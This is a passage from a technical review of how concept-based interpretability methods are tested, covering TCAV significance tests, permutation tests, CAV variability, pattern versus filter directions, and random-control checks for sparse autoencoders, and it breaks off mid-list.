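Adding explanations to the prompt did little to improve the simulator's score. In one experiment on dentists, physicians and surgeons, the SVD explanation used words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" to describe a concept that counts against "dentist", while the SAE explanation listed "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" in favour of "dentist". The simulator averaged 71.2% with either explanation. Gains were also small for word-level attributions and written justifications, which suggests a problem with the test as well as with concepts. They were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own knowledge helped less.

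Hiding the class names also has a flaw. Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose concepts are the class names, so it explains a prediction of "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon". This baseline contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method when the names were hidden, because it revealed that Class_0 means "surgeon" and the simulator could then do the task by itself. A real method could earn part of its score the same way if its concept words reveal the class.

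They recommend including this baseline in every such test, using tasks that the simulator can't easily solve alone, and choosing more texts that the classifier gets wrong. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step, so stronger models may make better use of explanations. For importance scores, it would also help to shuffle the scores among the concepts in the prompt and leave the words in place. If the simulator did just as well with the shuffled scores, its success would have come from the words and would not be evidence for the scores.

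## Statistical tests for concepts defined by examples

Concepts defined by examples need different tests because a CAV comes without a decoder. The analyst has no reconstruction to run through g and no full set of scores to compare with the output. The usual test fits the CAV many times and checks whether its score could be due to chance.

### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues start with the sensitivity of a single input, which is the dot product of the CAV v and the gradient of one class's logit:

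S(x) = v · ∇g(a)

TCAV, short for "testing with CAVs", turns these sensitivities into one number for the whole class:

TCAV score = (number of the class's inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of the class's inputs)

If a small step towards "stripes" raises the zebra logit for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means it lowers the logit for nearly all the photographs. Because the score ignores the size of each change, a concept that raises the logit very slightly for every photograph scores 1, as does a concept that decides the classification.

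Counting signs is uninformative when only linear steps separate the split point from the output. The gradient is then the same for every input, so any CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) therefore don't compute TCAV scores there in *Explaining Explainability*.

### Why random images also give a score

A classifier fitted to random photographs returns a direction because activations have so many dimensions. With at least 99 dimensions, a flat surface can separate almost any 50 points from any other 50, and a convolutional layer's activation often has tens of thousands of dimensions. The direction is meaningless, but its dot product with the gradient is almost never zero, so almost every input still counts for or against the concept. The signs may also split unevenly, because gradients for photographs of the same class can resemble each other, and a meaningless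 direction may then raise the logit for most of them.

As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with the same concept images and a new batch of random images each time. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean m of the R scores with 0.5:

t = (m − 0.5) / (sd / √R)

where sd is the standard deviation of the scores. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses (two in their case). In the image classifier GoogLeNet, the test removed a high score for "dotted" on zebras at one layer, and "striped" came first wherever the CAVs passed. TCAV scores also matched the approximately known behaviour of networks that Kim and colleagues trained on captioned images.

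However, the analyst chooses R, and a large R makes trivial effects significant. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, t is about 4.5, far beyond the usual thresholds, even though the concept has almost no consistent effect.

The 500 runs also use the same concept images. Suppose the concept is defined by 50 random photographs, several of which happen to show snow. All 500 directions then point partly towards snow, so their scores are similar. The t-test counts this similarity as evidence, even though another 50 random photographs would have given a different score. Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained to separate two sets of random images, instead of with 0.5. This removes the assumption that scores for meaningless directions average 0.5, but the concept's runs still all use the same concept images.

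### The permutation test

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) checked how often the t-test accepts concepts that should be irrelevant in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*. They tested two pairings that seemed unrelated, textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for the class "apron", at several layers of GoogLeNet. The t-test accepted every concept tested, a false positive rate of 100%.

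Their replacement is a permutation test:

1. Fit the classifier to the concept images and the comparison images with the correct labels. Compute the class's score and subtract 0.5, so that 0 means no consistent effect.
2. Shuffle the labels among the same images and fit the classifier again.
3. Compute the class's score along the new direction, again minus 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 500.
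5. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled fits whose score is at least as far from 0 as the real one.

For these images and this network, the shuffled fits show how extreme a score can be when the labels mean nothing. The test doesn't assume that such scores follow a normal distribution. Pfau and colleagues found that the scores aren't normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates their spread.

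Testing many concepts and layers requires a stricter significance threshold. With 15 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0033, so a concept passes only if at most one of 500 shuffled fits matches the real score. More tests therefore require more shuffles, but the program can stop testing a concept as soon as that concept can no longer pass, which in this example could be after two shuffles.

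With the permutation test, the false positive rate was 5% for colours and 13% for textures before the correction, and 0% for both after it. But Pfau and colleagues had also changed the score. Their method, RCAV (robust concept activation vectors), replaces the derivative with an actual step. It moves the activation 10 units along the CAV and records whether the probability of the class rises. To separate the two changes, they combined each score with each test for the textures, without the correction:

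| Test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

An analyst who adopts the permutation test but keeps the original TCAV score will therefore probably see less improvement than the headline figures suggest. Those figures also come from few cases. The percentages are consistent with 15 tests for textures (three textures at five layers) and 20 for colours (four colours at five layers).

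These also may not have been false positives, since nobody knows what GoogLeNet uses to recognise a shark. Zigzags might count as evidence against a shark, in which case a significant score would be correct. The permutation test checks whether a direction differs from those that meaningless labels produce. A texture direction can legitimately differ from these even if the texture matters little to the class.

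The opposite error is also possible with a permutation test on sign counts. If g is linear, every direction scores exactly +0.5 or −0.5 after the subtraction. Every shuffled fit then ties with the real one, so the p-value is always 1 and the test can't detect anything.

Separate evidence supports taking a step instead of a derivative. Pfau and colleagues trained a network on images of lymph node tissue in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous samples. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the prediction changed. At the layer where TCAV did worst, RCAV put pairs of images in the right order of sensitivity 92% of the time, while TCAV's derivative did so 45% of the time, no better than guessing. At three later layers, TCAV was right 68–70% of the time and RCAV 83–91%.

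### Why the direction settles but the score may not

A CAV also depends on which random images the analyst draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse this dependence for a fixed set of concept images and a growing number N of random ones. They measure a CAV's variability as the sum of its coordinates' variances, and prove that under mild conditions this sum falls in proportion to 1/N. Their experiments with images, text, tabular data and vision-language models confirmed this for N between 10 and 300.

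The variance of the TCAV score, however, stayed roughly constant as N grew in most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings. They attribute this largely to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose the estimated sensitivity of a zebra photograph has a standard deviation of 1/√N. If the true sensitivity is 0.1, the estimate is positive in 84% of fits with N = 100 and in 98% with N = 400. If the true sensitivity is 0, the estimate gets closer to 0 as N grows but is still positive in half of the fits. Since all photographs share the same CAV, borderline ones can also change sign together, so their changes don't cancel out in the class's TCAV score.

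The variance stays constant only if some inputs have a true sensitivity of exactly zero. If an input's sensitivity is only close to zero, enough data would determine its sign. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) found that the variance of the ordinary TCAV score on a bird dataset fell as the number of examples rose from 40 to 400, though more slowly than 1/N.

The two papers give conflicting advice on how to use a fixed number of images. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend a single fit with as many random images as possible to get a stable direction. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the images among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

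Schnoor and colleagues object that runs on fewer images have noisier directions, which pulls the average towards 0.5. In the zebra example with a true sensitivity of 0.1, a single fit on 400 images gets the sign right 98% of the time. If the images are split into four sets of 100, each fit is right 84% of the time, so the photograph contributes 0.84 on average instead of 0.98. Splitting the images makes the score steadier but makes the concept look less consistent than it is.

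### Replacing the sign with a soft vote

The α-TCAV method uses all the images for one CAV and replaces each input's vote of 0 or 1 with a value in between. It first divides the sensitivity of input i by τᵢ, the standard deviation that the sensitivity would have if the analyst redrew the images and fitted the CAV again:

tᵢ = S(xᵢ) / τᵢ

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(κtᵢ) over the class's inputs

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. κ sets how sharp the vote is. A very large κ reproduces the ordinary TCAV score, and a κ near 0 gives every input a vote of 0.5.

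Schnoor and colleagues derive two values of κ. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normal noise and no prior expectation. An input with t = 0.2 contributes 0.58, and one with t = 3 contributes 0.999. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same mean as averaging over s separate runs and no larger variance.

The soft vote reduces the instability without removing it. For an input with a true sensitivity of zero, the formulas give these variances:

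| Method | Variance of the vote |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.25 |
| Average of five runs | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1/2, to match five runs | 0.032 |

None of these values depends on N, because dividing by τᵢ rescales the noise to the same size however many images there are.

The bird experiments covered ten attributes and ten species, with 250 redraws of the images for each setting. The version of α-TCAV that matches five runs had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV had the highest. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit is knowing how certain each score is.

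### Separating a concept and pointing along it

All these tests measure how much a score varies by chance, so they can't detect an error that is the same in every fit. A linear classifier can make such an error because its weights are chosen to separate two sets of activations. The direction that separates them best may not be the direction in which an activation moves when the concept is added.

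Suppose an activation has two coordinates that depend on a concept s and an unrelated feature d, called a distractor:

a₁ = s + d

a₂ = d

The classifier has to isolate s. The first coordinate alone predicts s poorly because d varies from image to image. Subtracting the second coordinate removes d, since a₁ − a₂ = s, so the separating direction is (1, −1).

Now let the output be a₁ + 2a₂, which has the gradient (1, 2). Raising s by 1 raises a₁ by 1 and leaves a₂ unchanged, so the output rises by 1. But the sensitivity along the classifier's direction is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1, so the concept appears to lower the output. With enough images, nearly every refit would find a direction close to (1, −1) and give a TCAV score of 0, so the result would be highly reproducible but have the wrong sign.

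The direction (1, 0) gives the right answer because it describes how the activation changes with s. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) calls this direction a pattern and the classifier's weights a filter, following earlier work in neuroimaging. In a concept model, the filter would belong in the encoder and the pattern in the decoder. TCAV with a classifier's weights therefore uses an encoder direction where a concept gradient uses a decoder direction.

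To find the pattern, Pahde and colleagues use regression to predict each coordinate of the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation. When the label records only whether an image has the concept, the result is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, d has the same average in both sets, so it cancels out and leaves (1, 0).

The two directions also respond differently to scale. If one coordinate becomes ten times larger, so does the pattern's entry for it, while its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks to a tenth. Rescaling all coordinates to a similar size first reduces this problem, but according to Pahde and colleagues, people who fit CAVs commonly skip that step.

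The pattern also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose d is higher by 0.5 in the concept images, perhaps because most striped animals in them stand on grass. The difference of means is then (1.5, 0.5) and the sensitivity is 2.5 instead of 1, and adding more images of the same kind would not correct this.

Schnoor and colleagues encountered this problem in bird images, where some attributes are more common in certain species. A difference of means over all images partly reflects the species, so they also computed the difference within each species and averaged the results to get a species-balanced reference. The two reference directions could give considerably different scores. As the number of images grew, some α-TCAV scores moved slightly further from the species-balanced reference, because the random error shrank but the bias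 remained.

### Experiments with planted concepts

Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in three datasets to compare the two kinds of direction on real networks. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset and raised the brightness of 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. The third dataset contains synthetic birds in ten classes. Each class is defined by one part, such as the wings or beak, and all other parts are chosen at random.

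Pahde and colleagues could produce the same image with and without the concept, so they subtracted one activation from the other to get the true direction for that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, and for all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, the most common classifier for CAVs. The classifier was better at identifying which images contained the concept, as expected from its training. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend using classifier weights to detect concepts and patterns to measure or change a concept's effect.

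The synthetic birds also allow a test of the TCAV score. A network can only recognise a class by its defining part, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5. Concept directions computed as patterns gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while directions taken from classifier weights gave less extreme scores. For the wings, noise in the direction from the classifier weights made the sensitivity negative on some VGG16 images.

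Every method got a perfect result on ResNet18. This is probably weak evidence about the methods, because only averaging and one linear layer normally follow the network's last convolutional block. Any direction at that block would score exactly 0 or 1, and both count as perfect under the measure.

Pahde and colleagues also tested whether the directions help correct a network. They trained the skin cancer networks further with a penalty on their sensitivity along each direction for "timestamp", then used a pixel attribution method to measure how much of the prediction still came from the timestamp's area. For VGG16, that share was 0.62 after ordinary further training. The penalty reduced it to 0.26 with the pattern, but only to 0.54–0.60 with four types of classifier. The difference almost disappeared on ResNet18, where the share was 0.30 without the penalty, 0.28 with the pattern and 0.29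 with every classifier.

### Layers, entangled concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes, to examine three ways in which even a good direction can be misread.

CAVs for the same concept, such as "striped", are generally not equivalent across layers. Many networks replace negative values with zero between layers. Adding 1 to a coordinate before this step raises the result by 1 if the coordinate was 2, but changes nothing if it was −3, so no single vector at the later layer can reproduce both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs can match for all inputs only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly plus a periodic function whose period is the earlier CAV.

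The scores can therefore have opposite signs at different layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer of the Elements network and a negative one at the next, although the classifiers at both layers were over 93% accurate. The researchers measured how common this is with a consistency score, which is 1 if all layers agree on the sign and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but 23% of the concept-class pairs for Elements and 14% for the ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less. The researchers recommend fitting CAVs at several layers.

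**Entanglement.** In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't include colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. But since only triangles are red in this dataset, the network could use red as extra evidence of a triangle without making mistakes. Images of red squares would show whether it does, but the dataset has none.

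CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green". The recommended check is to compute the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts and compare it with the expected similarity.

**Position.** A convolutional layer has a separate set of values for each region of the image, so a CAV can give some regions more weight than others. When Nicolson and colleagues used concept images with stripes only on the left, they got a CAV for "stripes on the left". They recommend plotting the length of the CAV's entries for each region to reveal this bias. An analyst can also create the bias on purpose. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left scored high, while the CAV for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from random CAVs, which showed that the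 network's response depended on where the stripes were.

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma. With random images for comparison, the classifiers for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks" were only 50–65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the random images were replaced with images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. With either comparison set, many TCAV scores agreed across layers, and the irregular versions of the features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

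The cosine similarities cast doubt on those results. With the second comparison set, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity to only one other concept, its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the two CAVs were similar because they used the same comparison images. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores were consistent and medically plausible.

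## Random controls for learned concept dictionaries

Comparing a CAV with CAVs from random images is one use of random controls, which also work for concept models that learn a whole dictionary. The analyst replaces a component, such as the dictionary or the network's weights, with random values, repeats the evaluation and compares the results. If the random version does nearly as well as the real one, a good result is no evidence that the concepts are right.

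The method goes back to Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested pixel attributions by comparing their output on a trained network with that on a network with random weights. Kumar and Ahuja's randomised explanations for SURF follow the same logic. For discovered concepts, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports such a check on CRAFT. On a ResNet50 with random weights, the three most relevant concepts for "chain saw" were mainly about colour and looked very different from those of the trained network. CRAFT passes the check, but the check is easy to pass because random weights change the activations, so any method fitted to activations will find different concepts, whether or not its importance scores are correct.

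### Known features and poor recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. The SAEs also had 3,200 concepts, with about 20 active at a time, so these settings allowed a perfect dictionary.

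When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of concepts for each activation, recovered 99.9%.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can reconstruct the activations fairly well without finding most of the features because, with this distribution, the most common 7% account for half of all feature activity and the most common 9% for about 59%.

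A feature missing from the dictionary can't get an importance score. If the network uses a rare feature that the dictionary lacks, that feature's effect ends up in the scores of other concepts or in the error term.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part. They used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and gave each SAE 73,728 concepts, of which about 160 were active at a time in the main comparison. There were three restricted versions:

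- **Frozen decoder.** The concept directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what activates each concept are random and never change. The activation threshold and the decoder still learn.

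All three would pass a fitted-state check, since their training runs to the end.

To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described and graded 200 concepts from each SAE. The test was similar to Cunningham and colleagues', except that the model only had to predict whether a text would activate the concept. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 87% for the soft-frozen one (88% elsewhere in the paper). The frozen encoder did much worse, but about 30% of its concepts still scored above 0.7.

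Sparse probing tests whether a single concept can detect a property of a text, such as its sentiment or programming language. The evaluation picks the concept whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property, then trains a classifier on that concept alone, which would score 0.50 by guessing.

Causal editing uses the RAVEL benchmark. Suppose the model completes "Paris is in" with "France". The evaluation encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies some of Tokyo's concept activations into those for Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. A trained mask selects which concepts to copy. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

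| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the restricted SAEs match trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single SAE achieves all three results. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two from the soft-frozen decoder.

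#### How random the controls were

Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to align with the directions in which activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly from all possible directions instead, the explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and the probing score from 0.69 to 0.67.

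The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal more. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction of the form

Dₖ = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose u freely, so Dₖ can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any feature. A purely random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This rules out a close match, but a direction that is 0.6 similar to a feature can still change that feature considerably.

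When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the free part from 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. Learned directions therefore matter less to these evaluations than one would expect. They suspect that ordinary SAEs also learn largely through small adjustments. After 5% of one of their training runs, most directions were still close to their starting values, but explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

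#### What the editing scores show

An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the target attribute and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore a poor result, because it exceeds 0.5 by only a quarter as much as the trained SAE's score does.

The same baseline affects the experiments on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, where the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53. The gaps between trained and restricted SAEs are small there because none of them could edit the model well. Editing worked only in the middle of Gemma, where the trained SAEs beat every frozen encoder and every fully frozen decoder by a statistically significant margin, but the soft-frozen decoders did as well as the trained SAEs.

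Across all three settings, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

The result on probing is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, with tens of thousands of concepts to choose from, some will correlate with almost any property by chance. The frozen-decoder SAE also has a trained encoder, so its concepts can respond to real patterns in the text even though their directions are random. An analyst could give such a concept a sensible label, then compute a concept gradient along a direction that has little to do with the label.

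Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new type of SAE, using the same data and several random starting values, and reporting the gap separately for each evaluation.

### Networks with random weights

The other kind of control randomises the network and trains the SAE as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each matrix. The third was randomised in the same way but kept the trained token vectors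 at the model's input and output.

As a control that should fail, they also took the trained model and replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

A language model described 100 concepts from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether tokens marked in a set of texts were marked correctly. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The random versions of the smaller models had lower scores. Reconstruction measures for the trained and random models were also closer to each other than to those for the noise control.

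Loss recovered, a familiar measure, is uninformative for a random model. The model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE, so the SAE has hardly any performance to preserve.

#### Why random networks have readable concepts

Language is already sparse before a network processes it, since any particular word or topic is absent from most texts. Suppose the input to a layer is a = Dz, where only a few entries of z are active. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

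Wa = (WD)z

The layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the concept activations z the same. An SAE fitted to the output can therefore find concepts that correspond to particular words, even though the layer is untrained. Real layers are not linear, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks with a nonlinear step also seemed to preserve this structure and sometimes make it sparser. They do not establish which of these effects explains the results on Pythia.

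This supports a defense of SAEs. A random network computes something, even if it only passes on information about words, and an SAE that finds concepts for words may describe that computation accurately. The mistake would be to treat a readable concept as a sign that the network has learned something.

Results also depend on the data and the size of the model. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpretability scores did distinguish trained one-layer language models from random ones. In another study, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to a single input token, so the input contains less structure that a random network can simply preserve.

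#### A measure that did separate them

Heap and colleagues expected the concepts from random models to be simpler, so they measured how many different tokens activated each one. For every concept, they took the texts that activated it most and computed the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A concept that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

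In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. However, the noise control had high entropy throughout because its concepts responded to tokens without any pattern. High entropy therefore indicates abstraction only if the concept also has a description that predicts its activations. Heap and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

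Like the interpretability score, it doesn't use g, so it can't show whether a concept affects the output.

### Random projections and retrained classifiers

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy on the original task can also fail as a test, even though it does involve an output. A post-hoc concept bottleneck converts a trained network's activations into concept activations and feeds only these to a newly trained classifier. The classifier's weights are supposed to show how much each concept matters to each class.

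Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts with random directions and trained the classifier as usual. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts from common sources did only slightly better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

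They prove why this can happen when the activations occupy only m dimensions and the original classifier is linear up to its final conversion into probabilities. Let a = Uz, where U contains m perpendicular directions and z the position along each, and let P be the matrix of random concept directions. The concept activations are

c = Pa = PUz

If there are at least m random concepts, PU almost certainly has an inverse on these m dimensions, so the new classifier can work out z from c, rebuild the activation and do what the original classifier did. (The proof also allows a reversible function, such as tanh, after the projection.)

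For the earlier network with output 2a₁, a classifier that adds two arbitrary concepts, c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂, reproduces the output exactly. For the activation (1, 0.8), the concept activations are 1.8 and 0.2, and because both weights are 1, these are also the concepts' contributions. They add up to the output of 2, although both concepts contain a₂, which the network never uses.

To test whether named concepts keep their meaning, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, the dataset of coloured shapes from Nicolson and colleagues' experiments. Alongside the learned classifier, they applied a fixed one that used the correct rule for determining the class from shape, colour and texture.

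| How the bottleneck learned its concepts | Learned classifier | Fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, 25% of them randomly changed | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Very different images of the same concepts | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Guessing among the 36 classes would give an accuracy of about 0.03. The learned classifier compensates for wrong concepts so well that its accuracy is perfect in every row. Random labelling errors did little harm because they largely cancelled out in training. The detector's mistakes were consistent, so the bottleneck learned them.

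Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept activation "faithful" when it matches the true presence of the concept in the image, which differs from faithfulness to the network's computation. The random projections matter for both meanings. When an evaluation trains a new model on the concept activations, as ConceptSHAP's completeness does, that model may succeed by reconstructing the network's activation. Concept gradients are less prone to this problem because g stays fixed.

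### Refitting with another seed or less data

A simpler use of randomness is to refit the same concept model with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the concepts of two such SAEs one to one to maximize overall similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a concept as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

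Two SAEs with about 33,000 concepts each, fitted with different random seeds to the same Pythia-160M data in the same order, shared only 42% of their concepts. For SAEs with 131,000 concepts fitted to Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. More concepts reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Older SAEs with a sparsity penalty shared more concepts than TopK SAEs. Among nine Pythia SAEs fitted with different seeds, about 35% of the concepts in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

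Concepts found by only one SAE had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A good label therefore does not show that another fit would find the same concept. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

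The amount of training data also affects which concepts an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference even with little data, and more data did not consistently improve probing or editing results. The table gives the share of concepts in Gemma-2-2B that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's definition.

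| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU SAE with sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

For 67% of the small SAE's concepts, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on the partner, so the 2.2% doesn't mean that it learned unrelated concepts. The similarity between these partners was usually below 0.7, however. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, two SAEs learn the same dictionary only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. The pairs of cancelling directions in Delisle and Tan's proof show how uniqueness can fail.

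#### Whether unstable concepts matter

Low overlap would matter less if the concepts that change were unimportant. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and measured how often each concept reappeared. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable concepts damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable concepts to make up for their lower activity.

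This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important concepts in GPT-2 rarely recur. Both results may be correct, because Gerasimov and colleagues drew concepts at random from each group, while Delisle and Tan looked only at the top-ranked concepts. A few unstable but very influential concepts may barely change the average, but they would rank first by importance.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable concepts of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, which each SAE divides up differently. This suggests scoring such concepts as a group. For a group G, the sum of gradient times activation is

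Σ sₖ = (Σ zₖDₖ) · ∇g

with both sums over the concepts in G. If two SAEs' groups add the same vector to the reconstruction, and the gradient is the same, the groups get the same score even if no individual scores agree, as with dictionaries A and B. The price is a less specific explanation, since a group may contain concepts with very different labels.

### A random control for concept gradients

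These experiments remove some of the usual reasons for trusting the dictionary behind gradient scores, because good reconstruction, readable labels and successful probing can all occur with concepts that are partly random or that would not reappear if the dictionary were fitted again. Most of the experiments did not compute concept gradients, so they don't show that the scores themselves are wrong.

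Random directions also produce gradient scores of a plausible size. With the earlier gradient of length 50 in 768 dimensions, the concept gradient for a random direction of length 1 is typically about 1.8. In a dictionary of 10,000 such directions, the largest would be about 7. An analyst who looked only at the highest scores would see what seemed to be an influential concept.

The closest existing control is in Zhu and Luo (2026), *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of several image networks, ranked SAE concepts by their contribution to the logit of the correct class, and then either kept only the highest-ranked concepts or removed them. Keeping only ten concepts from the part of the dictionary shared by the networks preserved the prediction for 62–88% of images, while removing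 those ten preserved it for 26–48%. The learned dictionaries performed better than one made of random orthogonal directions.

That comparison may favour the learned dictionary for a reason unrelated to its meaning. A space can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions, whereas the SAE has many more concepts than dimensions and uses only a few at a time. A random perpendicular dictionary tends to spread an activation over all its directions, so any ten of them contain little of it. A fairer control would match the number of concepts and how many are active:

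1. Fit an ordinary SAE and a frozen-decoder SAE to the same activations, with the same settings. Draw the frozen directions from a distribution with the activations' covariance.
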